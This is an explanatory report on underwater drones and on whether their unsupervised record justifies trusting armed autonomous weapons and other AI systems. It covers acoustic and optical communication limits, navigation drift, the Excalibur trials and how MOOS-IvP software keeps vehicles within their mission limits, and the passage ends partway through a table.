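# Underwater drones as a precedent for weapons that act without a human in the loop

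## Underwater drones and the claim that they set a precedent

An unmanned underwater vehicle (UUV), or underwater drone, is a submersible without a crew. Navies, oceanographers and energy companies use UUVs to map the seabed, search for mines, inspect cables and pipelines and measure water conditions. Radio barely penetrates seawater, so nobody can watch or correct a submerged vehicle for what is often hours or days. Navies have accepted this for decades, but almost always with vehicles that carried sensors and no weapons.

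In 2025 and 2026, some underwater drones began to carry weapons, and people began to cite the drones' earlier record as a precedent. They argue that machines have long acted unsupervised under water and followed their orders, so people can trust weapons, and perhaps other AI systems, to do the same within fixed limits. The strength of this argument depends a great deal on which drones it refers to.

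### Kinds of vehicle and their naval jobs

A remotely operated vehicle (ROV) is steered by a person, usually through a cable. An autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV) carries out its mission without continuous human control, though it may still report in. Tokarick (2005), in *Employment Considerations in the Use of Unmanned Undersea Vehicles*, described military vehicles that would stay underwater for tens to hundreds of hours and surface occasionally to send data. The US Navy's definition of an unmanned undersea vehicle (UUV), which Tokarick quotes, includes only vehicles that are autonomous or nearly so and have no tether except perhaps a data link such as a fibre-optic cable. Most people count ROVs as UUVs too.

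The other way to sort them is by size. The US Navy's UUV Master Plan of 2004 had four classes. The smallest, which people can carry, were 3 to 9 inches (8 to 23 cm) across and could run for 10 to 20 hours. The largest were more than 36 inches (91 cm) across, displaced about 20,000 pounds (9 tonnes) and could run for far more than 400 hours. Navies have since built extra-large UUVs (XLUUVs) the size of a small submarine, such as the American Orca, the Australian Ghost Shark and the British Excalibur. Excalibur is 12 metres long, according to *US and UK achieve historic first with drone submarine torpedo launch* (Szondy, 2026). Size limits the harm a vehicle can do. A Mk 48, the US Navy's heavy torpedo, weighs 1.7 tonnes, which is more than a UUV in the 2004 plan's second-largest class displaces.

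Naval work for these vehicles falls into four jobs:

- **Reconnaissance** covers watching coasts and ships, and also gathering the data on temperature, currents and seabed that submarine crews need. Some of the vehicles are gliders, which travel for up to a month by changing their buoyancy.
- **Mine countermeasures** means finding, identifying and removing or destroying naval mines. It is dangerous for crews, and an obvious place to send a machine.
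- **Seabed work** is the inspection, repair, guarding or sabotage of cables, pipelines and other objects on the bottom. In a trial that Di Felice (2025), in *British submarine fires underwater drone from torpedo tube*, reported, the submarine HMS Astute launched and recovered a small UUV meant for this and for reconnaissance.
- **Anti-submarine warfare** is detecting, following and, in war, attacking submarines.

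The 2004 plan divided the work further, into nine missions ranked by priority. Reconnaissance was first and "time critical strike", assigned to the large class, was last. The US Navy had therefore planned for armed use about twenty years before anyone fired a torpedo from an uncrewed submarine.

### From research vehicles to extra-large ones

The first AUVs were scientific instruments. In 1957 the University of Washington's Applied Physics Laboratory began work on SPURV, a torpedo-shaped research vehicle that measured the surrounding water. For a long time, vehicles steered by cable did more conspicuous work. One of them, CURV, recovered a lost American hydrogen bomb from the seabed off Spain in 1966. According to Tokarick, the US Navy began seriously planning UUV systems in 1994. The first wartime test came in Iraq in 2003, when AUVs searched for mines at the port of Umm Qasr. During the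 campaign, UUVs covered two and a half million square metres of inland waterway, after which three ports could receive humanitarian cargo. Several of the US Navy's later mine-hunting vehicles were developed from the REMUS, a commercial survey AUV.

Extra-large uncrewed underwater vehicles (XLUUVs) have a much shorter and more troubled history. *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk* (O'Connor, 2026) reported that Boeing's Orca was about five years behind schedule, and quoted Bruce Jones of the Brookings Institution as saying that the United States had no major operational programme for large UUVs. China paraded two XLUUVs in September 2025, though Jones thought there was no real way to know whether they worked. Australia has put A$1.7 billion into Ghost Shark, which Shephard's *Could the Royal Navy's Type 93 programme follow the Ghost Shark playbook?* treats as a possible model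 for Britain. *US Navy partners with Anduril to develop XL underwater vessel* (Fletcher, 2026) reported that the Navy chose the defence company Anduril in March 2026 to develop another XLUUV. In September 2026 the uncrewed submarine Excalibur launched an exercise Mk 48 torpedo, which *Torpedo Fired From Uncrewed Submarine For The First Time* (Trevithick, 2026) described as a first.

Most of the experience with underwater drones comes from small vehicles doing surveys and mine searches. Operators are only beginning to gain experience with vehicles that could carry a heavy torpedo.

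### Who decides on an attack

Discussions of military autonomy usually sort systems by a person's role in "the loop", the sequence from detecting a target to attacking it. With a human *in* the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human *on* the loop, the machine can attack without approval while a person watches and can stop it. With the human *out* of the loop, nobody can approve or stop an attack once the weapon is active. The three labels describe only what people can do after someone has chosen to activate the weapon.

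The official American definition of an autonomous weapon system, as reproduced in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), is a weapon that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It explicitly includes weapons with a supervising operator, so it covers systems with a human on the loop as well as those with a human out of the loop. Others define the term differently, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, complained that no one can agree on what it means. The difference between supervised and unsupervised weapons has practical consequences under water, because an operator who cannot communicate with a weapon cannot supervise it.

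Bounded autonomy is a broader idea that is not specific to weapons. It is freedom to act without supervision within limits on task, area, time and permitted actions that people set beforehand. Under a survey order, an AUV might have to map one rectangle of seabed, stay three metres off the bottom, finish within ten hours and touch nothing. The order would normally include a lost-contact rule, which sets out what the machine must or must not do when it can no longer reach its operator. Tärnholm and Liwång (2022) studied something similar, underwater systems able to work for weeks without human interaction, and took a small unarmed AUV as their first case. They divided their analysis into technical, sociotechnical and governance layers, which is useful because a limit can belong to any of them. For example, a crew's habit of never sending a vehicle near a ferry route is a limit even if it is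 not written into the software.

Three familiar objects show how the definitions work, and where they creak.

An ROV on a cable that carries a demolition charge to a mine is not an autonomous weapon system. It has a human in the loop, who steers it, looks at the camera picture and triggers the charge. Its safety record, however good, is little evidence about the safety of unsupervised machines, because someone was supervising it the whole time.

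Nobody can watch or stop a survey AUV for most of its mission, but "out of the loop" describes it poorly because it is not a weapon and there is no attack for anyone to approve. It is the model case of bounded autonomy. If its software mistakes a rock for a mine, the result is a wrong mark on a chart, which a person can check before anyone acts on it.

Moored mines are hard to classify. They cannot steer, and old contact mines have no computer at all, but once a crew has laid and armed one, nobody chooses which ship sets it off or when. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies in the Maritime Environment* (2015), a paper from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), puts such mines at the lowest end of the autonomy spectrum. Whether a contact mine "selects" its target is debatable, since any hull will set it off. There is little doubt that CAPTOR does,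 an American mine in service since 1979 that holds a torpedo, listens for the sound signature of a submarine and fires when it detects a match. An anchor keeps a moored mine within a small area, but the mine may stay active for a very long time. UNIDIR points out that the 1907 treaty on contact mines requires free-floating ones to disarm within an hour but sets no such time limit for anchored ones.

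Most of the experience with machines moving on their own underwater comes from vehicles that were not weapons. The underwater weapons with the longest history of attacking on their own could hardly move. Anyone who cites "the underwater record" as a precedent needs to specify which of the two they mean.

### The precedent argument

Set out in full, the argument has four steps.

1. Navies have long let UUVs act out of contact with their operators.
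2. The vehicles stayed within their limits, and their failures were tolerable.
3. The limits explain this good record. Special features of the sea, or the fact that the work was unarmed, do not.
4. The same limits can therefore hold for weapons and for other AI systems.

This report has assembled the argument from claims made by different sources. UNIDIR reported in 2015 that some people regarded the "uncluttered" sea as a low-risk and uncontroversial place to "test the waters" for autonomous weapons. The think tank CNAS (2021) traced the American use of autonomous functions in weapons back to the air-defence computers of the 1950s, which gives the argument's first step a longer history than UUVs alone provide. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the American directive on such weapons, argued in War on the Rocks that the war in Ukraine had shown AI-enabled weapons to be necessary,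 because electronic warfare can cut the link to remotely piloted ones. Seawater disrupts communication with underwater drones much as jamming does with aerial ones, so the same reasoning applies to them, but a need for such weapons does not make them reliable.

Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security risks of autonomous weapons. Schmitt and Thurnher's *Out of the Loop* had responded to an earlier report by the same organisation, arguing that such weapons are not unlawful in themselves. Neither position depends on UUVs. *When Robots Rule the Waves?* (Sparrow and Lucas, 2016) comes closest to examining the precedent directly. Sparrow, who helped found a committee for robot arms control, and Lucas, who taught at the US Naval Academy, wrote that they came to the subject from somewhat contrasting positions.

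They used CAPTOR as their test case. Versions of it had been in service since 1979 without much international protest, which suggested to them that concerns about freedom of navigation need not rule out autonomous weapons at sea. But they gave three reasons for caution. CAPTOR stays in one place. It is promoted as an anti-submarine weapon, so people on surface ships may feel they have little to fear from it. And it had not yet killed any noncombatants; they expected opinion to shift sharply the first time an autonomous weapon hit a merchant or passenger ship.

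These reasons support different conclusions. If people tolerate CAPTOR because it stays in one place, that gives some support to the third step, since staying in place limits the area where it can act. The fact that it threatens only submarines is reassuring because hardly any civilians travel under water, so that reassurance depends on where the weapon is used. A clean casualty record is weak evidence of safety unless we know how many live CAPTORs navies laid, for how long and in what traffic.

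### What evidence would test each step

The first step is the safest, at least for surveys, but how much control the navies really handed over needs checking. UNIDIR notes that most unmanned underwater systems need some autonomy simply because satellite navigation does not work under water. Letting a vehicle hold its course and depth is different from letting it decide what to blow up. Mission orders would settle how much was handed over if they showed how long each vehicle was out of contact and which decisions it could make in that time.

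The second step requires counts of missions run, vehicles lost, limits breached, and the consequences of each failure, not just a list of successes. These are hard to collect at sea because the isolation that makes autonomy necessary also hides failures, and UNIDIR asked how anyone would know whether a system out of contact was working as intended. Some losses do become public. O'Connor reported that in September 2026 Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed to have captured two American AUVs in the Strait of Hormuz. Whether such a loss is tolerable depends on the payload, since losing a live torpedo to an adversary would be more serious than the expense of losing a sonar.

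The argument depends mostly on the third step, which has strong rival explanations. Sparrow and Lucas gave several reasons why robots can operate more easily at sea. There are few kinds of terrain and almost no legitimate commercial traffic beneath the surface. Military and civilian vessels are easier to tell apart with sonar and radar than fighters and bystanders are with sensors on land, and the few civilian submarines keep mostly to oil rigs and cables. Sparrow and Lucas concluded that if robots ever learn to tell targets apart anywhere, it will be at sea. That is encouraging for naval weapons, but it weakens the precedent, because success in the easiest setting is weak evidence about harder ones. UNIDIR doubted that the sea is so easy, because the waters worth fighting over, such as the Red Sea, are crowded, and the sound signatures stored in a weapon become outdated as ships wear and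 undergo refits. To separate the explanations, researchers would have to compare the same vehicle under the same limits in empty and busy water, or armed and unarmed vehicles on otherwise similar missions.

The fourth step depends on the kind of limit the vehicle must obey. A vehicle can use its own instruments to check a boundary, a depth or a deadline, imperfectly, but without understanding anything about the people nearby. "Attack only enemy warships" is a different kind of limit. Sparrow and Lucas pointed out that obeying it may require telling an enemy frigate from a neutral one of the same class by its behaviour, or recognising that a crew has surrendered. No survey AUV has ever had to do either, so even a thousand faultless surveys would not show whether a machine can. Relevant evidence would come from trials of armed vehicles operating out of contact, among mixed traffic that their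 planners had not scripted. For AI systems outside the sea, the first question is whether their work has limits, like a boundary or a deadline, that a machine can check for itself.

Governments may not wait for such evidence. UNIDIR warned that technologies that people come to see as acceptable at sea might spread elsewhere. It cited aerial drones, which militaries armed within years of first using them for reconnaissance, and Aegis, an automated air-defence system built for warships that engineers had already adapted for use on land.

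## Why operators lose contact with a submerged vehicle

Seawater conducts electricity, so it absorbs radio waves. The absorption is usually measured by skin depth, the distance over which a wave's strength falls to about 37% of its starting value. In ordinary seawater, for frequencies up to about 100 megahertz, the skin depth in metres is roughly 250 divided by the square root of the frequency in hertz. At 1 megahertz, in the AM radio band, it is about 25 centimetres. GPS and Wi-Fi use frequencies more than a thousand times higher, and their signals fade within a centimetre or so. A vehicle therefore loses its data link and satellite navigation at the same time when it dives.

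Navies can send some radio signals to submerged vehicles at very low frequencies (VLF), from 3 to 30 kilohertz. At 20 kilohertz the skin depth in seawater is 1.8 metres, and a powerful shore station can reach an antenna 10 to 20 metres down and thousands of kilometres away. Such stations broadcast tens to a few hundred bits per second, enough for short written orders. The vehicle cannot reply by VLF, because a transmitter needs an enormous antenna and far more power than a submersible has. Operators could use VLF to order a vehicle to stop, but not to find out whether it had stopped or whether there had been any reason to stop it.

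### Acoustic links

Sound gets much further. It travels through seawater at about 1,500 metres per second, so every kilometre adds about two-thirds of a second to a message's journey. The sea absorbs sound too, and absorption rises steeply with frequency. Engineers often estimate it with a formula that the acoustician William Thorp fitted to measurements in the 1960s. In its usual modern form, with the frequency f in kilohertz, the loss in decibels per kilometre is:

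0.11f² / (1 + f²) + 44f² / (4,100 + f²) + 0.000275f² + 0.003

The first two terms represent boric acid and magnesium sulphate, which are dissolved in seawater and absorb energy from the passing wave. At 10 kilohertz the four terms are 0.11, 1.05, 0.03 and 0.003, which add up to about 1.2 decibels per kilometre. At 100 kilohertz, where the formula is less exact, they are 0.11, 31.2, 2.75 and 0.003, for a total of about 34.

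A loss of ten decibels cuts a signal's power to a tenth. Over one kilometre, a 10-kilohertz signal loses about a quarter of its power to absorption, while a 100-kilohertz signal keeps one part in 2,500. Over 20 kilometres, absorption weakens the 10-kilohertz signal by 24 decibels and the 100-kilohertz signal by 681. A receiver can cope with a 24-decibel loss, but no receiver could detect what remains after a loss of 681. Signals at every frequency also weaken as they spread out.

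Long range therefore requires a low frequency, which limits the data rate. A link's capacity grows with the width of its frequency band, and low frequencies offer only narrow bands. JANUS, an acoustic signalling method that NATO adopted as a standard in March 2017, uses a band about 4 kilohertz wide around 11.5 kilohertz and sends 80 bits per second. An experimental version around 115 kilohertz, with a band 22 to 38 kilohertz wide, reaches 423 to 730 bits per second, but by Thorp's formula its signal loses 37 decibels per kilometre, compared with 1.5 for the standard version.

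Echoes also blur the signal, because sound that bounces off the surface or the seabed arrives later than sound that travels directly. *E2E-WAVE* (2026), a study of underwater video, used sea measurements in which copies of a signal arrived over a span of 100 to 130 milliseconds. At 80 bits per second, that is long enough to send eight to ten bits.

Equipment in use is therefore slow. At around ten kilometres, the net rate is often below 200 bits per second, according to idw's *Buoys* (2026), which describes acoustic networks that the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE is developing. In *An Asynchronous Triggered MAC Protocol for Underwater Acoustic Networks* (2026), nodes tested in lakes and coastal waters sent 1,000 bits per second and kept a stable link up to 5.5 kilometres. The modems in *Is DRL-based MAC Ready for Underwater Acoustic Networks?* (2026) sent only 100 bits per second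 and needed about five seconds between transmissions. *Towards a Connected Heterogeneous All-Medium Integrated Network (CHAIN) for Converged Connectivity* (2026) gives higher figures of a few thousand bits per second at long range and tens of thousands at moderate range. Part of the difference probably comes from what each source counts, since error correction and repeated packets use up some of the raw rate.

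Acoustic links work best when the signal travels straight up, because there are fewer echoes. *Transmit Beamforming for High-Rate Underwater Acoustic Communications* (2026) cites a 2021 system for sending data up from a seabed lander. Its data rate multiplied by its range exceeded 600 kilobits per second times kilometres, equivalent to 60 kilobits per second over ten kilometres. But a vertical link needs a receiver overhead, and a ship or buoy waiting there reveals roughly where the vehicle is.

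A vehicle can also move to where sound carries better. *Sea Trial Validation of the ROS-DESERT Middleware with Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (2026) describes a November 2025 trial in the Gulf of La Spezia in which an AUV looked for the depth where sound travelled slowest. Sound bends back towards that depth, so it carries further. But a vehicle cannot move to the best depth for communicating while it stays three metres off the bottom for a survey.

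### What a person can decide over 20 kilometres

A message from an AUV 20 kilometres from its support ship takes 13 seconds to reach the ship, and the reply takes another 13. In those 26 seconds, a vehicle moving at 3 knots covers about 40 metres, so nobody on the ship can steer it around a rock.

The sonar image of the find might be one megabyte, or 8 megabits. Sending it would take about 28 hours at the JANUS rate of 80 bits per second, or about 27 minutes at 5,000 bits per second. The faster rate is optimistic at 20 kilometres, since Fraunhofer's network often gets less than 200 bits per second at 10 kilometres.

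Short messages are far more practical. Fraunhofer and a German military research centre designed a format for commands and sensor reports that uses 128-bit packets, according to idw. The table compares the time it would take to send one packet, a small picture cut from the sonar image (64 by 64 pixels in 16 shades of grey), and the whole image. These times exclude the 13 seconds of travel time each way.

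| Message | Size | At 80 bits per second | At 5,000 bits per second | What a person could decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 128 bits | 1.6 seconds | under 0.1 seconds | Recall the vehicle, change its area, end the mission |
| Contact report | 128 bits | 1.6 seconds | under 0.1 seconds | Order a second look, or accept the vehicle's classification |
| Small picture of one object | 16,384 bits | 3.4 minutes | 3.3 seconds | Judge whether the object resembles a mine |
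| Full sonar image | 8 megabits | 28 hours | 27 minutes | Check the object and its surroundings independently |

A person can therefore keep a good deal of control over where the vehicle goes and whether it continues, but properly approving an attack is harder. A 128-bit report has room for a position, a type code and a confidence score, and an operator could use it to approve an attack in about half a minute. There would formally be a human in the loop, but the operator would be accepting the machine's classification with no way to check it.

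An operator can reasonably wait for a picture of a mine on the seabed, since the mine will still be there the next day. But a ship travelling at 15 knots moves 1.8 kilometres in the time it takes to send the small picture at 80 bits per second and get an answer back. If the vehicle sends the full image at 5,000 bits per second, the ship moves more than 12 kilometres before the answer arrives. The same delay is a serious handicap when following a submarine.

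Better compression could shorten the wait. In the *E2E-WAVE* study, researchers simulated sending video over channels measured at sea, at raw rates of 2,300 to 4,600 bits per second. Their system sends a small number of learned codes, from which the receiver rebuilds the picture. Murky scenes scored better than clear ones because they contained less detail to reproduce. Sending less data this way makes sense for a survey, but someone deciding whether to attack would want to know which details came from the camera and which the software had filled in.

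### Light, cables, relays and surfacing

Optical modems are faster than acoustic ones but have a shorter range. Blue or green light can carry millions of bits per second through water. *Robust and Active Visible-Light Integrated Photonics on Thin-Film Lithium Tantalate* (2026) cites a loss of about 0.25 decibels per metre for green light in deep-sea water. That is about 200 times the loss Thorp's formula gives for sound at 10 kilohertz. The paper's own laboratory link ran at 100 gigabits per second over 3 metres and 64 gigabits per second over 9 metres.

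Commercial optical modems are slower but more useful at sea. According to *Machine Learning for Underwater Optical Wireless Communication Systems* (2026), Sonardyne's BlueComm 200 reaches 2.5 to 10 megabits per second at up to 150 metres, and Hydromea's LUMA X reaches up to 10 megabits per second at up to 50 metres. At 10 megabits per second, the 8-megabit image takes less than a second to send. But the operator or a relay has to be within 150 metres, so optical links are good for unloading data to a dock or another vehicle but useless for supervising a distant one. Florida Atlantic University and Hydromea are combining the two methods, using sound for commands and light for bulk data. Marine Technology News' *FAU Receives Grant to Transform Underwater Robotic Communication* (2026) reported in June that a year of tests was still to come.

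A cable avoids nearly all these limits. An optical fibre carries gigabits per second with a delay of less than a millisecond, so people can steer ROVs by live video. Most ROV cables reach no more than a few kilometres, though thin disposable fibres can reach tens. But a cable can snag or break, and it ties the vehicle to whatever holds the other end.

Relays shorten the distance a signal must travel underwater. A buoy or small boat picks up the vehicle's acoustic signals and passes them on by radio or satellite. L3Harris, which makes an acoustic modem for this purpose, gives a range of 10 kilometres from the surface gateway, depending on conditions. The company also tested a relay called Rock Lobster off Hawaii in July 2026, alongside an uncrewed surface boat. Seapower Magazine's *L3Harris’ “Rock Lobster” Acoustic Communications System Advances AUKUS Undersea Warfare Capabilities* (2026),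 which carries the company's account, describes the test as successful but gives no range or data rate. There is little independent evidence, and according to *Towards a Connected Heterogeneous All-Medium Integrated Network (CHAIN) for Converged Connectivity*, almost no one has systematically studied the conversion from sound to radio or light in real sea conditions.

The vehicle's remaining option is to surface or raise an antenna. A basic Iridium satellite modem, of the kind underwater gliders have long carried, sends about 2,400 bits per second, so the sonar image still takes nearly an hour to send. Newer terminals are hundreds of times faster, but the vehicle needs room for the antenna. The longest delay is usually the wait until the vehicle next comes up.

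| Link | Range | Data rate | Delay | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acoustic modem | About 10 km, sometimes more | Often under 200 bits per second at 10 km; thousands or more at shorter range | 0.67 seconds per km | Others can hear it |
| Optical modem | 50 to 150 m | 2.5 to 10 megabits per second | Negligible | Needs clear water and a near neighbour |
| VLF broadcast | Thousands of km, to a depth of 10 to 20 m | Tens to a few hundred bits per second | Negligible | The vehicle cannot reply |
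| Cable | A few km; tens of km with thin fibre | Gigabits per second | Under a millisecond | Can snag, and ties the vehicle to its host |
| Relay buoy or boat | About 10 km from the relay, then worldwide | That of the acoustic part | Acoustic delay plus about a second | Someone must put it in place |
| Surfacing | Worldwide | 2,400 bits per second to hundreds of thousands or more | About a second, once at the surface | Exposes the vehicle |

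### Navigation drift

Without GPS, a vehicle has to work out its position from its last known one by tracking its speed and heading, and errors build up. If it measures only its speed through the water, it cannot detect a current, so a current of half a knot will carry it about 9 kilometres off course in ten hours.

Good vehicles navigate much more accurately by combining inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation, with a Doppler log, a sonar that measures speed over the seabed. The error is typically 0.1% to 0.5% of the distance travelled. In ten hours at 3 knots a vehicle covers about 56 kilometres, so its calculated position is off by 56 to 280 metres. A heading error of a tenth of a degree causes almost 100 metres of error over that distance. The Doppler log needs an echo from the seabed and typically works only within a couple of hundred metres of it, so drift can be much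 worse when a vehicle is far above the bottom in deep ocean.

Drift matters for bounded autonomy because a limit on area is only as accurate as the vehicle's estimate of its own position. A vehicle programmed to stay 200 metres clear of a shipping lane could enter the lane while its instruments showed it safely outside. Planners can widen the margin, but it has to grow with the time since the last reliable position.

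A vehicle can correct the error by surfacing for GPS, comparing the seabed with a stored map, or timing signals from acoustic beacons at known positions. Better clocks help with the beacons, because a timing error of one millisecond shifts the calculated distance by 1.5 metres. In 2025 the British took an optical atomic clock called Tiqker to sea aboard Excalibur. The Royal Navy (2025) reported that the clock could smooth out noise that causes navigation drift, which would let submarines stay submerged for longer. *Atlantic Bastion plans advancing*, a British government account of the vehicle's first year, makes a similar claim but gives no figure for how much drift the clock removed. A clock cannot detect a current, so it is at most part of a solution.

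### Silence by choice

Both surfacing and transmitting can reveal a vehicle. At the surface, radar or a lookout may spot its hull or mast, and a receiver may get a bearing on its radio signal. Under water, an ordinary modem sends sound in many directions, and a nearby enemy hydrophone can pick it up even if the enemy can't decode the message. Engineers can make the signal harder to notice by spreading it thinly over a wide band, but this generally lowers the data rate further.

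UNIDIR distinguished between whether communication with an underwater system is possible and whether it is desirable. Silence helps a vehicle hide and gives an adversary fewer chances to jam it or take it over, but it also prevents operators from updating the mission, checking the vehicle's condition or locating it. UNIDIR concluded that these systems' most useful feature is also their most worrying. During a mission lasting weeks, a war could end without that information reaching the vehicle.

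The British government's defence innovation agency is paying for trials of a partial remedy. The Maritime Executive's *UK Tests Out Drone Boats for Maintaining Comms with Submersibles* describes a plan to scatter sail-powered boats, each about 1.2 metres long, where they can pick up acoustic signals from Excalibur. Matthew Ratsey, whose company ZeroUSV makes the larger boat that will carry them, said that direct communication is not always desirable or possible, and the small boats could listen passively and provide assurance.

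The boats would reveal little themselves, but Excalibur would still have to make a sound for them to hear. As described, the boats only receive, so they could let operators know where the vehicle is but not stop it. VLF lets operators send an order, but they can't see its effect. A human on the loop needs to be able to monitor the vehicle and stop it while there is still time to act.

Whether a vehicle's silence is forced or chosen matters a great deal to the precedent argument. Better modems can help a vehicle that is unable to communicate, but they do little when its commander has ordered silence. Operators of civilian survey vehicles rarely need to hide them, so they can follow in a boat and check on them by modem. In the La Spezia trial, an Italian Navy ship and an inflatable boat monitored the AUVs continuously. Concealment is far more important for an armed vehicle on a wartime patrol.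 Some of the good record of survey vehicles may therefore come from closer supervision than people could give a weapon.

### The 2025 Excalibur trial

In July 2025, during the exercise Talisman Sabre, operators in Australia controlled Excalibur while it was in British waters. The Royal Navy (2025) reported successfully testing communication with the submerged vehicle from more than 10,000 miles (16,000 km) away. The Australian Department of Defence (2025) described the event more narrowly, as a demonstration that Australia could transfer control of the vehicle's mission back to Britain from Jervis Bay, on the Australian coast. The British government's later account dates the trial to August, which must be a mistake, because the Australian statement came out on 23 July.

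None of these official accounts describes the link. It cannot have been direct, because any radio signal from Australia that could penetrate the water would have been a one-way VLF broadcast, and sound would have taken about three hours to arrive. The commands must have crossed most of the world by satellite or telecommunications cable and then reached Excalibur by another link, perhaps an acoustic modem on a nearby boat or buoy, a raised or floating antenna, or a cable.

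Excalibur plausibly carries an acoustic modem, though nothing published confirms or rules this out. Its builder, MSubs, fitted an earlier XLUUV with a Sonardyne instrument for long-range tracking, command and control, according to Shephard Media's *Sonardyne, MSubs collaborate on autonomous naval capabilities*.

Some reports claimed more than the official ones. Army Recognition's *British Navy conducts remote intelligence mission with undersea robot XLUUV Excalibur* called the trial a real-time intelligence mission and mentioned satellite communications. The Royal Navy's announcement mentions neither an intelligence mission nor real-time control. The trial is also easy to confuse with another at the same exercise, in which the three countries and Japan used acoustic signals to give an underwater vehicle its tasks. The Royal Navy described the two as separate, and Japan Ministry of Defense's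 *Japan’s participation in an experimental exercise on maritime autonomous systems* (2025) places the acoustic tests at Jervis Bay.

The trial shows that allies can pass control of a large underwater vehicle between control centres on opposite sides of the world. They had practised with other vehicles in October 2024. According to the Australian Department of Defence, operators in the United States controlled systems near Jervis Bay, and operators at Jervis Bay controlled systems off the American coast. Once a message reaches a satellite or a cable, another 16,000 kilometres adds only a fraction of a second. The difficult part is the last few kilometres, through the water. The published accounts give no data rate, delay or depth for this stretch, and they do not report how long contact lasted or which commands the operators sent.

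The trial probably took place in easy conditions. New Atlas' *Royal Navy robotic sub controlled from 10,000 miles away* places Excalibur in the waters of its home base at Plymouth, where support boats and shore stations would have been close by. Allison (2026) noted in *Britain calls in industry for fleet of drone submarines* that the vehicle was a demonstrator with no operational role. Nobody has published evidence that the same link would work far out at sea, or with an enemy listening. The trial was meant to keep people in control, so its success is not evidence of how Excalibur behaves when nobody can reach it.

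## How a vehicle is kept within its orders

Operators who won't be able to communicate with a vehicle have to set its limits before launch. For a long time this was fairly easy, because the vehicles made few decisions. *Nested Autonomy for Unmanned Marine Vehicles with MOOS-IvP* (Benjamin, Schmidt and colleagues, 2010) describes early missions as lists of waypoints, each with a depth and perhaps a speed. The sensors only collected data, which people analysed after recovery, and operators limited risk by making missions as predictable as possible. Newer vehicles can change their route in response to what they detect. Much of the trust behind the precedent argument therefore comes from experience with vehicles that made few decisions.

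### From planning to recovery

A mission is first written as a file, and *Introduction to the IvP Helm and Behaviors*, an MIT lecture (Benjamin, 2026), gives a simple example. The vehicle travels round five waypoints at 4 metres per second, repeats the circuit once, and returns to its starting area at 2 metres per second. The software counts a waypoint as reached when the vehicle comes within 5 metres of it, or comes within 15 metres and then starts to move away. Without the second condition, a vehicle pushed slightly wide by a current might keep circling back to the same point. After the second circuit, the software sets a variable called RETURN to "true", which ends the survey and starts the journey home.

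The planner then adds limits that the vehicle can check with its own instruments:

| Limit | What the vehicle measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted area | Its calculated position | The error grows while it is submerged |
| Maximum depth | Water pressure | Gives no warning of the seabed |
| Minimum height above the seabed | A sonar echo from the bottom | A slope may rise faster than the vehicle can climb |
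| Maximum time | A clock | Time may run out far from the recovery point |
| Energy reserve | Battery charge | The energy needed to return depends on the current |

The energy reserve has to change during the mission. A vehicle 15 nautical miles from its recovery point needs five hours to return at 3 knots. Against a current of half a knot it needs six, so a five-hour reserve would leave it 2.5 nautical miles short.

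Benjamin points out in *The OpRegionV24 Behavior* that a time limit also helps people find a missing vehicle. After an hour at 3 knots, a vehicle could be anywhere within 5.6 kilometres of its last known position, an area of about 97 square kilometres. After ten hours, the area is a hundred times larger.

If the vehicle reaches a limit or has a fault, such as a leak, a failed sensor or old data, it may return home or abort the mission. Many survey AUVs are built to be slightly buoyant, so they abort by stopping the motor and floating to the surface.

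The lost-contact rule needs more thought, since a submerged vehicle is out of contact most of the time and can't treat every silence as an emergency. Planners can have the rule take effect when an expected contact, such as an hourly acoustic message, doesn't arrive. The vehicle might then continue, which is reasonable for a survey in quiet water but not if the missing message was going to cancel the mission. It might go to a rendezvous, which makes it easier to find but relies on its navigation and battery. It might surface, which restores GPS and radio but exposes it to passing ships and anyone hunting for it. Or it might shut down, which prevents further action but leaves it drifting or lying on the bottom.

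No single fallback suits every mission. In 2005, British scientists lost a research AUV, Autosub2, under an Antarctic ice shelf, where floating upwards could only have pinned it against the ice. An armed vehicle needs separate rules for its movement and its weapon. If it loses contact, it could reasonably continue along its route but lose its permission to fire.

### How MOOS-IvP chooses a course

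MOOS-IvP is open-source software for steering uncrewed vessels. The US Office of Naval Research funded it, and researchers from MIT, Oxford and a US Navy laboratory developed it. By 2010 they had run it on several types of UUV, including the REMUS 100 and REMUS 600.

The software usually runs on a separate computer from the main one, which controls the vehicle's motor and fins. The main computer sends the software the vehicle's current position and speed, and the software sends back the heading, speed and depth to follow. The software's developers call this arrangement the "backseat driver".

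The program that makes the decisions is called the helm. It contains modules called behaviours, each with one job, such as following waypoints or avoiding another vessel. The helm typically goes through the following steps one to four times a second:

1. It reads new data from the sensors and other programs.
2. It determines which behaviours should be running.
3. Each active behaviour scores the possible headings, speeds and depths.
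4. A solver finds the combination with the highest weighted total.
5. The helm sends that combination to the main computer.

In symbols, if behaviour *i* has weight wᵢ and gives an action *x* the score fᵢ(x), the solver chooses the *x* that maximises:

w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … + wₖfₖ(x)

*An Overview of MOOS-IvP and a Users Guide to the IvP Helm* (Benjamin, Schmidt and colleagues, 2013) gives a sample configuration that allows 360 headings, 16 speeds and 101 depths, or 581,760 combinations. Each behaviour supplies its scores as a set of simple linear pieces, so the solver can discard groups of pieces that cannot contain the best answer instead of scoring every combination separately. According to the manual, the helm always finds the combination with the highest total score.

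Suppose a vehicle is surveying along heading 090, due east, and another vessel is in its way. It can continue on 090 or turn left to 060 or 030. The survey behaviour gives these headings scores of 100, 70 and 30. The collision-avoidance behaviour gives them 0, 60 and 100. The survey's weight stays at 1 while the weight for avoidance varies:

| Heading | Survey score | Avoidance score | Total, avoidance weighted 2 | Total, avoidance weighted 1 | Total, avoidance weighted 0.4 |
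|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 090 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | **100** |
| 060 | 70 | 60 | 190 | **130** | 94 |
| 030 | 30 | 100 | **230** | **130** | 70 |

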